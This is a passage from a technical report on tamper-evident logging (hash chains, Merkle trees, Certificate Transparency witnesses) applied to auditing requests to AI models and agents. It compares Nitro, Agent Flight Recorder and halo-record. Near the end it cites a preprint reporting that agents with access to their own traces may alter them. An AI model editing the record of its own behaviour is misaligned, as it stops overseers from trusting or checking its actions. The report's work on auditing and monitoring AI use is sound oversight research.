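None of this helps against someone who controlled the logging machine from the first day, such as a dishonest administrator who planned ahead. That person could copy A(0) before the machine erased it. Forward integrity protects only entries written before the attacker gained control, so it would protect none of the entries in this case.

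The scheme does help against people who decide to alter the log only after the entries are written. One use Schneier and Kelsey list is a machine held by someone only marginally trusted, who may later want to change past entries. An executive who ran an honest log for a year and then regretted one request would find that the key for that entry was no longer on the machine. This may cover a fair share of insiders, if Forethought is right that many potential misusers are opportunists.

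### The delay before protection

Changing keys protect a log entry only after the machine has computed the entry's authentication code. An ordinary Linux computer records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. These records wait in a queue until a separate program processes them, and an attacker who gains full control of the machine quickly enough can edit them first.

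*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system designed to close this gap. The system calls that make up a break-in happen shortly before the attacker has full control. Zhao and colleagues assume that this interval is too short to send the records to another program but long enough for a quick calculation. Nitro therefore computes each code inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, as soon as it records the call. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel without rebuilding it.

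Nitro keeps a secret state S, a key K and a running tag T. For each entry M, it makes these updates:

- new T = T ⊕ (MAC of M under K), where ⊕ combines two strings of bits
- new K = F(S, 1) and new S = F(S, 0), where F is a one-way function and both use the old S

The old key and state are then gone, as in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. Nitro also periodically stores a copy of the tag, encrypted with a single-use mask, F(S, 2). An auditor with the starting secrets can recompute these copies, and the last one that matches shows how much of the log is intact. The encryption prevents truncation. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, stored its tags in readable form, so an attacker could cut the log back to any entry and replace the current tag with the old one.

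Once Nitro has protected an entry, it doesn't need to write the entry to disk immediately. At the chosen settings, it moves entries from a first memory buffer to a second every 200 milliseconds, and from there to storage once a second. An attacker who breaks in before entries reach storage can destroy them, but an auditor will be able to tell that they are missing.

### Nitro's speed and its lost entries

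Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 processor cores, recording 68 kinds of system call and repeating each experiment 30 times. The seven stress tests included simulating a mail server, running a program that only reads and writes, and compiling the Linux kernel. Lighter tests used ordinary software such as the Firefox browser and the Nginx web server.

Nitro's developers measured extra processor time rather than events per second. QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system they could find, added between 15.9% and 895.1% to a job's processor time, so the worst case took almost ten times the normal amount. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower in the lighter ones. In tuning runs on the stress tests, the settings they chose kept average overhead below 32%.

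A logger that can't keep up drops entries. The shares lost in three of the stress tests were as follows:

| Logger | Mail server | Reading and writing | Compiling Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 93.9% | 98.0% | 30.9% |
| eAudit, which is not tamper-evident | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | 35.7% | 52.1% | 9.8% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0% |

The system in the third row uses the same cryptography as Nitro but still loses up to half the log. Adding the cryptography to eAudit also raised its overhead almost sixfold, partly because all the processor cores shared a single key that changes after every entry, so they had to take turns. Nitro gives each core its own key and tag. In the mail-server test at the heaviest load, this change accounted for 80% of the variation in running time, and less frequent transfers between buffers accounted for most of the rest.

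The system's designers took these measurements themselves, and they tested the competing loggers under very heavy load. QuickLog2 lost entries largely because the standard Linux logger underneath it discards them under load.

Nitro also detected the tampering in all 20 runs of each of the two attacks its designers tried, and correctly recovered the untouched entries. In one attack, the attacker broke in using 25 system calls and then cut off the end of the log at random.

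A loss of 2.2% is still worrying if the log is to be used as evidence. If the losses fell at random, an attack of 25 system calls would have about a 42% chance of losing at least one entry, and an attacker might overload the machine on purpose to cause more losses. The NoDrop system loses nothing because it makes programs wait until it has recorded their calls, but Nitro's overhead was on average more than ten times lower.

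### What this means for model requests

Speed is much less of a problem when logging requests to a model than when logging system calls. A program can make hundreds of thousands of system calls a second, while one call to a large model usually takes seconds. *Agent Flight Recorder* added a median of 48 microseconds per event, about 0.001% of a five-second call.

Nitro was tested on small events, which averaged 24 bytes in the mail-server test, but a model's input can be very large. If an agent sends 400 kilobytes of code and instructions, that input is almost 17,000 times as large as the average mail-server entry. A computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second would still need less than a millisecond to hash it.

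A company can therefore tolerate waiting for the log, as NoDrop does and most operating systems can't. The server can record and protect each entry before it passes the request to the model, and the harness can do the same before it runs a tool call. This matters most when the tool call is an attack on the logging machine, because its entry will be safe before the attack begins. It also means that an overloaded logger delays work instead of losing entries. Staff will complain about the delays, and the company needs to resist letting requests through unlogged.

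Storage is the bigger burden. A million requests a day, at 400 kilobytes each, come to 400 gigabytes, while Schneier and Kelsey's hashes and codes would add only 64 megabytes. Much of the 400 gigabytes is repetition, because an agent's harness typically resends the whole conversation with each call. The company can store each piece of text once and put its hash in every entry that uses it.

A log of model requests shouldn't drop repeated ones, though, because forty attempts at the same forbidden edit are much more revealing than one. A variant called Nitro-R discards duplicate system calls before they reach the log, which removed about 88% of redundant entries in the stress tests. Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary version where integrity matters more.

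An AI company also has the simpler option of sending each log entry to a trusted machine at once. Schneier and Kelsey recommend this for any machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one. Servers in a data centre have such a connection, unlike most of the machines Schneier and Kelsey had in mind, such as electronic wallets that contacted a bank now and then. Changing keys are still worth having as a second layer, because they protect entries during an outage and in the moments before the copy arrives. But the main question for the company is then who controls the machine that receives the copies.

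The company would also have to keep track of many chains, because thousands of servers can't share one key any more than 36 processor cores can. Auditors can merge the entries by time if the servers' clocks agree, as Zhao and colleagues did with the streams from each core. Auditors also need to know that they have every chain, since an operator could withhold a whole chain and leave the others intact. The opening messages in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme give the trusted machine a list of logs to expect, but a server that never contacted it would not be on the list.

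## Logs that outsiders can check: Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets anyone check which security certificates exist for which websites. Its designers assumed that a log's operator might be dishonest. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme doesn't work against an operator who is dishonest from the start, so outsiders who want to check an AI company's own log need a design like Certificate Transparency's.

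### Why the web needed public logs

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, so an attacker who deceives or breaks into any one of them can get a certificate for the bank's address and impersonate the bank. The bank may never find out, because only the victims see the false certificate.

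*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013; RFC 6962) sets out a remedy. Authorities send their certificates to public logs, which are supposed only to grow. For each certificate, the log's operator returns a signed receipt promising to add it to the log within a fixed time. Browsers reject certificates without a receipt, so authorities have a strong reason to log them. The bank can then search the logs for its own address. Logging doesn't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, and the bank still has to notice it and get the authority to revoke it.

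The log's operator could still issue a receipt and never add the certificate, or add it and then delete it a week later. Some operators also have a stake in what the logs contain. DigiCert, for example, issues certificates and runs logs that record them. An AI company that kept the log of how it used its own models would be in a similar position.

Crosby and Wallach had already designed a data structure for this situation in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). In their model, many clients send events to an untrusted logger, and auditors challenge it to prove that it has recorded them correctly. They were concerned with insiders who had enough access to subvert the logging system itself. They also pointed out that a log isn't tamper-evident unless someone audits it, whatever cryptography it uses, because a logger's operator who knows that an entry won't be audited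 can change it without being caught.

### A tree of eight entries

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. A Merkle tree combines the entries' hashes in pairs instead, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. Here is the tree for a log of eight entries, which could be certificates or requests to a model:

```
                abcdefgh  (root)
              /          \
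         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
    |    |  |    |    |    |  |    |
    1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The letter a stands for the hash of entry 1, and ab stands for the hash of a and b together. In the notation used for hash chains:

- a = H(0, entry 1)
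- ab = H(1, a, b)
- abcd = H(1, ab, cd)

The 0 and 1 mark whether the program is hashing an entry or a pair of hashes. Without them, a forger could join a and b end to end and present the result as an entry whose hash is ab.

The root depends on all eight entries. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, which makes a checkpoint (called a "signed tree head" in the Certificate Transparency documents). The tree is lopsided when the number of entries isn't a power of two, but that number determines its exact shape, so everyone builds the same tree.

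### Proving that entry 6 is in the log

Suppose an auditor has the latest checkpoint and a copy of entry 6, and wants to know whether the log contains it. The operator sends three hashes: e, gh and abcd. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. f = H(0, entry 6)
2. ef = H(1, e, f)
3. efgh = H(1, ef, gh)
4. root = H(1, abcd, efgh)

If the last value matches the root in the checkpoint, entry 6 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. The auditor has not read any other entry, or even received the hashes of most of them.

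If the operator had changed one character of entry 6 after signing the checkpoint, the auditor's f would no longer match the one in the tree. To reach the same root, the operator would have to find replacements for e, gh or abcd that cancel out the change, which would require breaking the hash function.

### Proving that the log has only grown

Now suppose the auditor saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries. The root at that time was H(1, abcd, ef), because the first four entries made one half of the tree and the last two made the other. The log has since grown to eight. The operator again sends three hashes, this time abcd, ef and gh, and the auditor does two calculations:

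1. H(1, abcd, ef) should give the old root.
2. H(1, ef, gh) gives efgh, and H(1, abcd, efgh) should give the new root.

The same abcd and ef go into both calculations. If both results are right, the first six entries must be the same in both trees, and the auditor has a consistency proof. If the operator had rewritten entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different abcd, and no single value of abcd would pass both checks.

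This also catches truncation, which was a hard problem for Schneier and Kelsey. An operator who deletes entries 5 and 6 and writes others in their place ends up with a different ef. If the operator instead cuts the log back to five entries, the auditor's signed checkpoint for six shows that the log used to be longer. Once the proof has passed, the auditor can discard the old checkpoint and keep only the new one.

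### What the proofs cost

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, needs 30. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so 30 hashes take 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log* lists about 1.5 billion entries for that log, so its inclusion proofs would need up to 31 hashes.

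With a hash chain, the auditor would have to follow every link from the entry in question to the end. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of a billion, that would average half a billion links, or 16 gigabytes even if each link needed only a 32-byte hash of the entry. Crosby and Wallach reported that for a log of 80 million events, a chain might need 800 megabytes, while their prototype's proof took 3 kilobytes.

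Writing to the tree is also fast. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, signing a new checkpoint for each, and 10,500 a second when the signing happened elsewhere. A million requests a day to a company's models would average about 12 a second.

A chain works well for an auditor who plans to read the whole log, but the tree is much better for checking a single request or confirming each morning that the log still contains yesterday's entries.

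### Two versions of the same log

The proofs connect an entry to a checkpoint and one checkpoint to another, but they don't show that everyone received the same checkpoint. A company can therefore show different logs to different parties, which is called a split view. Suppose entry 6 is a request from the chief executive, and the company builds two trees. In the tree it shows to its outside auditor, the request is for a model that sides with a named person, while the tree it shows to a regulator has a request for a model that sounds more polite. Both trees can keep growing for years, and each party will receive valid proofs for its own version.

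The auditor and the regulator can expose it by comparing checkpoints. If their checkpoints have different roots for the same number of entries, they hold two contradictory statements signed by the company. If their checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, they can ask the company for a consistency proof from the smaller to the larger, which it won't be able to produce.

In 2013, Laurie and colleagues described the logs as "untrusted" and expected everyone who used them to compare checkpoints, a practice known as gossip, but left the method to a separate document. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling still gave no method in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162, 2021). They acknowledged that an operator can get around the checks with a split view, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. This is a considerable retreat for a system meant to remove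 the need for trust. Split views have occurred in practice, according to *Follow up from weekly meet*, a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project.

### Witnesses who countersign

A witness compares a log's checkpoints on everyone's behalf. It stores the last checkpoint it saw, and when the operator presents a new one, it requires a consistency proof from the old to the new. It adds its signature to the new checkpoint only if the proof is valid, and it never needs to see the log's entries. Anyone who relies on the log can then refuse a checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures.

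*Building a transparent keyserver*, a guide to adding a transparency log to a service that hands out public keys, claims that users are safe from a split view unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the operator. This slightly overstates the protection. Suppose there are three witnesses and a checkpoint needs two signatures. One dishonest witness can sign both versions of the log, while the operator shows one version to the second witness and the other version to the third. Each version then gets the two signatures it needs, even though only one witness colluded with the operator.

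If there are *n* witnesses and a checkpoint needs *k* signatures, a split view requires at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses. When a checkpoint needs only one signature out of three, a split view requires no dishonest witnesses, because the operator can show each witness a different log. When it needs all three, a split view requires three dishonest witnesses, but the log can't issue valid checkpoints if any witness is offline.

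Witnessing is an established part of newer transparency logs like the one in that guide, but for certificates, browsers have mostly relied on redundancy. An IETF draft notes that browsers often require receipts from two or more logs, and Cloudflare describes an example policy that requires different organisations to run those logs. Under such a policy, an attacker who wants to hide a certificate has to corrupt at least two operators.

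Browser makers also check whether log operators keep their promises. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reports that in March 2025, Chrome's auditing repeatedly found valid receipts for certificates that the two logs did not yet contain. This looks like a breakdown rather than fraud, because both logs had been having trouble staying online for more than a week, but Chrome still retired them.

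### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, a monitoring service called Cert Spotter raised an alert about Yeti 2022, one of DigiCert's logs. Cert Spotter had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root, which did not match the root DigiCert had signed.

Andrew Ayer, who runs Cert Spotter, traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. He took the correct hash of that entry and flipped its bits one at a time until he got a value that was in the tree. The first byte was 10110110 instead of 10110111. He thought the most likely cause was a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) also found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

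DigiCert could not repair the log. It had already signed a root that included the wrong hash, so it would have needed a certificate that produces that hash, and nobody knows how to construct one. It also couldn't sign a corrected root for the same number of entries, because two different roots for one size would look like a split view. DigiCert made the log read-only, and Chrome retired it on 21 July 2021.

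Web users noticed nothing, because the browsers' rules already required each certificate to carry receipts from several logs, and only one of those logs had to be in good standing when a browser checked. Ayer (2021) points out in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that seven other logs had failed earlier without affecting users.

A company with only one log of internal AI use would be worse off. After a failed check, it would have no second log to fall back on, and an auditor might not be able to tell a random bit flip from deliberate tampering. The company could prevent some of these failures with little effort by having a second machine recompute the tree from the stored entries before anyone signs the root. This would probably have caught the error in Yeti 2022 while DigiCert could still fix it.

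It also helps if somebody else keeps a full copy of the log. In *Oak 2022* (2022), the operators of another log describe scanning it in March 2022 for entries with wrong timestamps. They found 3,483 suspicious entries, compared them with Google's mirror of the log, and identified 370 as corrupted. They retrieved the correct data for all 370 from the mirror. They would have known from a checkpoint alone that something was wrong, but not what the entries used to contain.

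### The CT2 signing key

DigiCert lost an older log, CT2, after an intruder got into its servers on 2 May 2020 through newly disclosed flaws in Salt, the software that DigiCert used to manage them. One of those servers held the key that signed CT2's receipts.

Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, reported the break-in to a public mailing list the next day on DigiCert's behalf. The intruder could have requested the key from the Salt server. DigiCert doubted that this had happened, because the intruder was openly running other programs on the machines and didn't seem to realise what they held. But DigiCert couldn't rule this out, so it assumed the key had been compromised. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) told customers, more gently, that the key "may have been exposed".

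Someone who has a log's signing key can sign false checkpoints and receipts for certificates that no log contains, but can't change the checkpoints that other people already hold. DigiCert therefore looked for the last checkpoint it had signed before the break-in, from about 5 p.m. local time on 2 May, and advised people to distrust any receipt issued after it. The older entries were still safe, because a rewritten version would not have been consistent with that checkpoint. If the log had depended on signatures alone, a stolen key could have put every entry in doubt.

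Chrome retired CT2 on 19 May 2020. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) explained that Chrome treats nearly every log failure as intentional because it cannot tell intentional misbehaviour from accidental. Removing CT2 altogether would have made millions of certificates stop working. Chrome could retire it without breaking any of them because each certificate that relied on CT2 also had a receipt from at least one other log in good standing. Chrome even kept counting CT2 receipts from the day after the break-in towards the number that a certificate needed.

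An AI company could copy the strict part of this policy and respond to a failed check the same way whether or not anyone can show that the failure was intentional. Whoever runs the log would then gain nothing by claiming it was an accident. The lenient part works only if other logs record the same events.

### Keeping the entries inside the company

An AI company can't publish its staff's prompts, but it can publish or hand over checkpoints, because a root tells the reader nothing about the entries beneath it. The entries stay on the company's servers, and the checkpoints go to the board, an outside auditor or a regulator. (Posting them to a blockchain is another way to get them out of the company's hands.)

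What a recipient can check depends on how much else it receives:

| The recipient has | It can confirm | It can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and consistency proofs | The number of entries, and that nobody has changed the earlier ones | What any entry contains |
| Also one entry and its inclusion proof | That this entry was in the log when the company signed the checkpoint | Whether the entry is true, or what the others contain |
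| Also every entry | Everything the log contains | Whether the company left something out |

Even the first row is useful. If the log normally grows by a million entries a day but grows by only ten thousand one day, a regulator can ask why. Checkpoints also make backdating harder, because they can show that a reviewer's approval dated Monday was added to the log after Tuesday's checkpoint.

The company can still rewrite anything it has added since the last checkpoint. With daily checkpoints, an executive who regrets a request at 10 a.m. may have until midnight to get rid of it, while checkpoints every minute would leave almost no time. Each checkpoint is roughly 1.2 kilobytes, including a consistency proof for a log of a billion entries, so publishing one every minute would take less than 2 megabytes a day. Certificate logs are moving in this direction too. Since April 2025, Chrome has accepted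 a new type of log whose operators must promise to add entries within one minute, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy.

The three recipients would detect split views more easily than browsers do, because there are only three of them and they know each other. They could compare roots by email once a day instead of using a gossip protocol. This works only if they are independent of the company's leadership, and a chief executive may have a lot of influence over the board and a say in hiring the auditor. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda notes that trusting an operator also means trusting whoever controls it in future. An arrangement that depends on the present board is weaker than one that includes a regulator.

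### Entries that nobody has read

A witness who sees only hashes can't tell whether the company has real records that match them. The company could add a million random strings a day to its log, and every consistency proof would still be valid. It could also record real requests, delete the text later and keep only the hashes.

This trick fails quickly with public logs, because monitors download every new entry and rebuild the tree themselves. Laurie and colleagues add that if entries stay unavailable for long, monitors should treat this as misbehaviour by the log. A private log needs a similar rule. The company must produce any entry the auditor asks for, with its inclusion proof, and a missing entry counts against the company.

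Auditors can enforce the rule against large-scale deletion by asking for entries at random. If the company has destroyed 1% of its entries, an auditor who asks for 300 has about a 95% chance of asking for at least one that was destroyed. If it has destroyed one entry in a million, the chance is about 0.03%. To catch a single deletion, an auditor needs a reason to ask for that entry, such as a tip from an employee or a training job that appears in the compute records with no matching request.

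When the auditor finds the gap, the log proves that an entry existed and roughly when the company added it. That may be enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't establish what an executive asked for unless someone else kept a copy of the entry.

The proofs can also leak some information about other entries. The inclusion proof for entry 6 contains e, the hash of entry 5. If entry 5 is short and predictable, the recipient can guess its text, hash the guess and check whether the result matches e. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

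### Who would notice a bad entry

Certificate logs work well largely because many people have a reason to read them. Each web address has an owner who knows which certificates they ordered and will be alarmed by one they didn't. The owner can recognize such a certificate without judging anyone's intentions. Most owners never look at the logs themselves, but they can use a service like Cert Spotter, and browser makers run their own checks.

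No outsider has the stake in an AI company's prompts that a website's owner has in its certificates. If entry 6 asks for a fine-tuned model that sides with a named person, that person doesn't know the entry exists. An auditor who reads it has to work out whether it belongs to an approved study, which takes far longer than recognising a certificate for one's own website. There are also few such auditors, because the company has to let each of them see its secrets. Even certificate logs raise a confidentiality problem, because hostile readers can use them to find web addresses that the owners hadn't advertised.

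The closest equivalent to a website's owner is probably the employee whose name is on the entry. A company could send its staff a weekly list of the requests logged under their accounts and ask them to report any they don't recognise. This would help expose a colleague who borrowed someone's session, or an agent that acted under an engineer's name without being asked. It would not expose an executive who made the request personally, and an engineer running forty agents might fail to recognise many of the requests on the list.

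Another advantage of certificate logs is that browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes them nearly useless and gives even a dishonest authority a reason to log. DigiCert announced that from 1 June 2026 it would log all its public certificates, including those it makes for testing, and cited Chrome's policy as the reason (DigiCert 2026). A model, by contrast, will normally answer a request whether or not anyone has recorded it. To get the same effect, an AI company would have to make its own systems refuse unlogged work. For instance, the scheduler that assigns processors to training jobs could require an inclusion proof for the request behind each job and check it against a checkpoint that an outside witness has signed.

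## Audit trails built for language models and agents

Hash chains and Merkle trees work the same way whatever the entries contain. A company that logs its use of AI still has to decide what goes into an entry and which program writes it. Three systems from 2026 make these choices differently. The system by Ojewale and colleagues records how an organisation trains, approves and deploys a model. *Agent Flight Recorder* records each action that an agent takes. halo-record is free software for companies that sell AI agents and want to show customers what the agents did.

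### From training run to deployment

Ojewale and colleagues begin with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model gave the advice, what settings it had and who approved it. That information often exists, but it is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. Their design, published in January 2026, collects it in one log:

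| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Training | Start and end of fine-tuning, test results, saved copies of the model, registration of a dataset |
| Deployment | Start and completion, changes to who can use the model, changes to its prompts or settings |
| Operation | Metadata about each request and reply, safety filters that triggered, incidents |
| Human decisions | Approvals, waivers of normal controls, formal statements (for example, that the company had a licence for the training data) |

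Each entry has an identifier, a time, the system and person involved, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A free-form field holds the details. The entry also has its own hash, the previous entry's hash and, optionally, a signature.

The human decisions are the most useful addition for catching insiders. A waiver, for instance, names the person who let a project skip a normal control and gives the reason and any time limit. An organisation can also require every deployment to have an earlier approval that covers it, and a program can then search the log for deployments without one.

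The design has three layers. Small programs called emitters produce the entries, an append-only store chains them together, and auditor's tools check the chain, filter entries and export a selection. The company can log each export too, so it knows who read what.

The researchers built a small Python version. An engineer adds an emitter to a training script with a few lines of code, and a manager records an approval by answering questions at a command line. Another emitter sits in front of a running model and stores hashes of each request and reply, with an optional short preview. The log is a text file with one entry per line, and a checker reports the first entry where the chain breaks. This showed that the parts fit into common training and serving software without much rewriting. The paper calls the overhead modest but gives no timings, and reports no attempts to tamper with the log.

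It also claims that an auditor who replays the hash chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. This claim is too strong for the prototype. Its chain uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can change the log and rebuild the chain to match. The full design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, which would help reveal such changes.

A reviewer looking for a secret loyalty could learn from this log that someone fine-tuned a model, which dataset they used, and who approved it. The reviewer would need another record to find out what that person had typed to an agent beforehand.

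### One agent action in eight parts

The designers of *Agent Flight Recorder*, published in September 2026, had in mind cases such as a coding agent that deletes a company's live database. They split each action into eight parts. For the engineer's change to the learning rate, these would be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The edit that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules that checked the edit, and their results |
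| Human approval | Who approved the edit, when, and what the approver saw on screen |
| Execution | The exact command that ran |
| Effects | The changed file, or an error message |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent had consulted, and whether it was working on a test system or a live one |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program and tools |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that passed on the task, if any, and the authority it passed on |

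Separating intent from execution lets an auditor notice when the harness ran something other than what the model proposed. Recording what the approver saw partly addresses the problem Zhao raises with the bare "confirm" click.

None of the eight parts is reserved for the instruction that the engineer typed. This is a serious omission for a company worried about its own staff, because that instruction may be the clearest evidence of intent. The designers also deliberately leave out the model's reasoning. They argue that it takes different forms in different models, that it raises privacy concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. An AI company logging its own models wouldn't face that last problem.

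The recorder stores the full content of each event separately from a short record. The record holds the event's number, a hash of the content, the hash of the previous record, and a few plain details such as the time and the name of the tool. The hash chain and the Merkle trees cover only these short records.

### Anchoring the log on a blockchain

The recorder groups events into batches, called epochs, and builds a Merkle tree for each. If M(t) is the root of the tree for epoch *t*, the recorder computes:

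R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

It then writes R(t) to a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. The blockchain also stores the epoch's number, the time and the account that sent the value. This step is called anchoring, and the blockchain serves roughly as a witness. If the company later deletes all of epoch 7, its remaining records no longer produce the R(8) stored on the blockchain.

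Anchoring more often costs more but leaves less time in which somebody can rewrite recent entries. The designers measured how much computation 100 anchors took on a test network, and then estimated the cost of logging 100,000 events at one per second:

| Events per epoch | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
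| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Fees on these networks change constantly, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. At the same prices, a company that anchored once a minute would pay about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network and almost $10,000 a day on Ethereum itself, however many requests it logged. Anchoring on a fixed schedule also avoids revealing how heavily the company's staff use its models. If the company anchored after every hundred events instead, anyone could estimate that usage by counting the anchors.

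The designers recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. They think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where both sides have already chosen an auditor. An AI company can name its auditor and regulator in advance, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain. The best reason to use one anyway is that an executive couldn't get a value removed from Ethereum, but might be able to pressure an auditor into discarding a checkpoint.

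A blockchain alone doesn't rule out a split view, because the company could anchor two logs from two accounts. Everyone therefore has to know which account is official. Somebody outside the company also has to watch for late or missing anchors, since the company can stop sending them.

### How Agent Flight Recorder performed

The designers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events, trying each attack at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last event because no later entry depended on it. Adding Merkle trees exposed all the edits and deletions.

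They also recorded a second, false version of events that split off from the true one. Both versions passed the chain and tree checks, and only a comparison with the anchored values exposed the false one, which it did at all ten positions. This test matters most for catching insiders, because an administrator who edits one entry and rebuilds everything after it creates this kind of false version.

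Perfect scores are to be expected, because they follow from the mathematics if the code has no bugs. They also don't cover every attack, since an intruder can still delete the most recent events before the next anchor. The designers acknowledge that detecting this requires a copy on another machine.

In the speed tests, about one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing an epoch and signing the blockchain transaction. The designers say a real system could send the transaction in the background. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain text log. Most of these tests used simulated agents, but the designers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent and found a smaller delay.

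The eight parts made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, the designers looked for the entry showing which safety rule had checked a harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. But the designers had planted the attack and written the questions. A version with fields but no cryptography did equally well, so a company could get this benefit from better-organised logs alone.

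### halo-record and its planned witness service

Brian Kuan, who previously worked at the compliance company Vanta, wrote halo-record for businesses that buy an AI agent and can't check what it does with their data. PyPI, the main public site for Python software, lists 12 June 2026 as the release date of version 0.1.1.

After a developer adds one line of code to an agent, halo-record writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval to a hash-chained file. It can also import records from other logging tools, and it labels each one with its source. The developer can turn the file into a web page for the customer that shows whether the chain is intact.

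According to PyPI's *halo-record*, the software logs a hash and a redacted summary, never the original inputs. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that the software redacts by matching common formats for secrets and personal data. That may catch a password or a card number, but an AI company's secrets include things like a new training method, which has no standard format.

The PyPI page describes the log as one "the vendor runs but cannot edit", but later says that the vendor can delete a bad day from the log and re-seal the chain. When Brian Kuan announced the software in *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, readers asked what use the chain was if its holder could rebuild it. Kuan replied that the protection comes from publishing check values on a schedule, and that a customer would notice a missing one.

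The software can therefore send a witness the number of records and the latest hash. A witness can't detect an action that the software never recorded, so the description on PyPI again goes too far in calling the count and hash proof of completeness.

Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a financial interest in persuading people that they need an outside witness. The failures of other self-held logs show that they do, and because the witness protocol is open, nobody has to buy Kuan's service. One reader complained that no well-known organisation runs a witness yet, and Kuan agreed that somebody outside the vendor had to run one.

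### Comparing the three

| | Ojewale and colleagues | *Agent Flight Recorder* | halo-record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main events | Training, deployment, human decisions | Each step from proposed action to effect | Tool calls, model calls, data access, approvals |
| What it keeps of the prompt | A hash and an optional preview | Nothing specific to the human instruction | A hash and a redacted summary |
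| Who can check it | Anyone with the file | Anyone with the short records, their proofs and access to the blockchain | Anyone with the file; a witness's values are needed to expose a rebuilt chain |
| Does it expose an administrator who edits an entry and rebuilds the chain? | Not in the prototype | Yes, for anchored entries | Only with an independent witness |
| Does it expose an action that nobody recorded? | No | No | No |

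Nian and colleagues propose a scale with four levels of log protection: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Kuan's file and the Brown University prototype would both reach the third level. But the scale leaves out who holds the check values and keys. A signed log may give less protection than a hash-chained log with an independent witness if an insider controls the signing key.

*PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026), a draft internet standard, requires a log to declare which of three claims it supports: that its entries are consistent with one another, that it is complete when compared with an outside anchor, or that an outside witness can confirm when it existed. Anyone can check the chain without permission to read the entries. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes another common format, with required fields for the agent's identity, its action and the outcome.

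Published evidence for all three systems comes from prototypes, simulations and early users. None of their developers reports a trial with working auditors or inside a frontier AI company. Kuan told Help Net Security that adopters were mostly engineers and security researchers "kicking the tires". The largest simulated log for *Agent Flight Recorder* had 10,000 events, which a company making a million requests a day would produce in about 15 minutes. The case for deterring insiders depends heavily on whether an audit trail changes how people behave, and Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments to test this.

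### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

A 2026 preprint by Qin, Schmotz and colleagues reports that agents with access to their own traces may alter them. Even without that result, letting an agent write to the record of its own behaviour would be poor security practice. The agent should have no permission to change stored entries, the program that writes them or that program's settings.

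This is a weakness of halo-record, which runs inside the agent's own process. Kuan chose that position because a proxy, a program that relays requests between the agent and the model, doesn't capture the agent's own code reading a database or sending an email. He is partly right. A proxy can capture the command the model outputs, and usually the result when the harness sends it back to the model. It can't confirm that the harness ran the command, or capture what else a script did after it started. But an agent that can run arbitrary commands may have the same permissions as a recorder in its own process.

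An AI company can avoid choosing between these positions by recording in two places outside the agent:

1. A gateway, through which requests to the model pass, records the full input, the model version and the reply.
2. The runtime, which executes the model's tool calls, records each command and its result.

Both should send their entries to a separate, append-only log server. The agent's account should have no access to any of the three beyond sending its requests.

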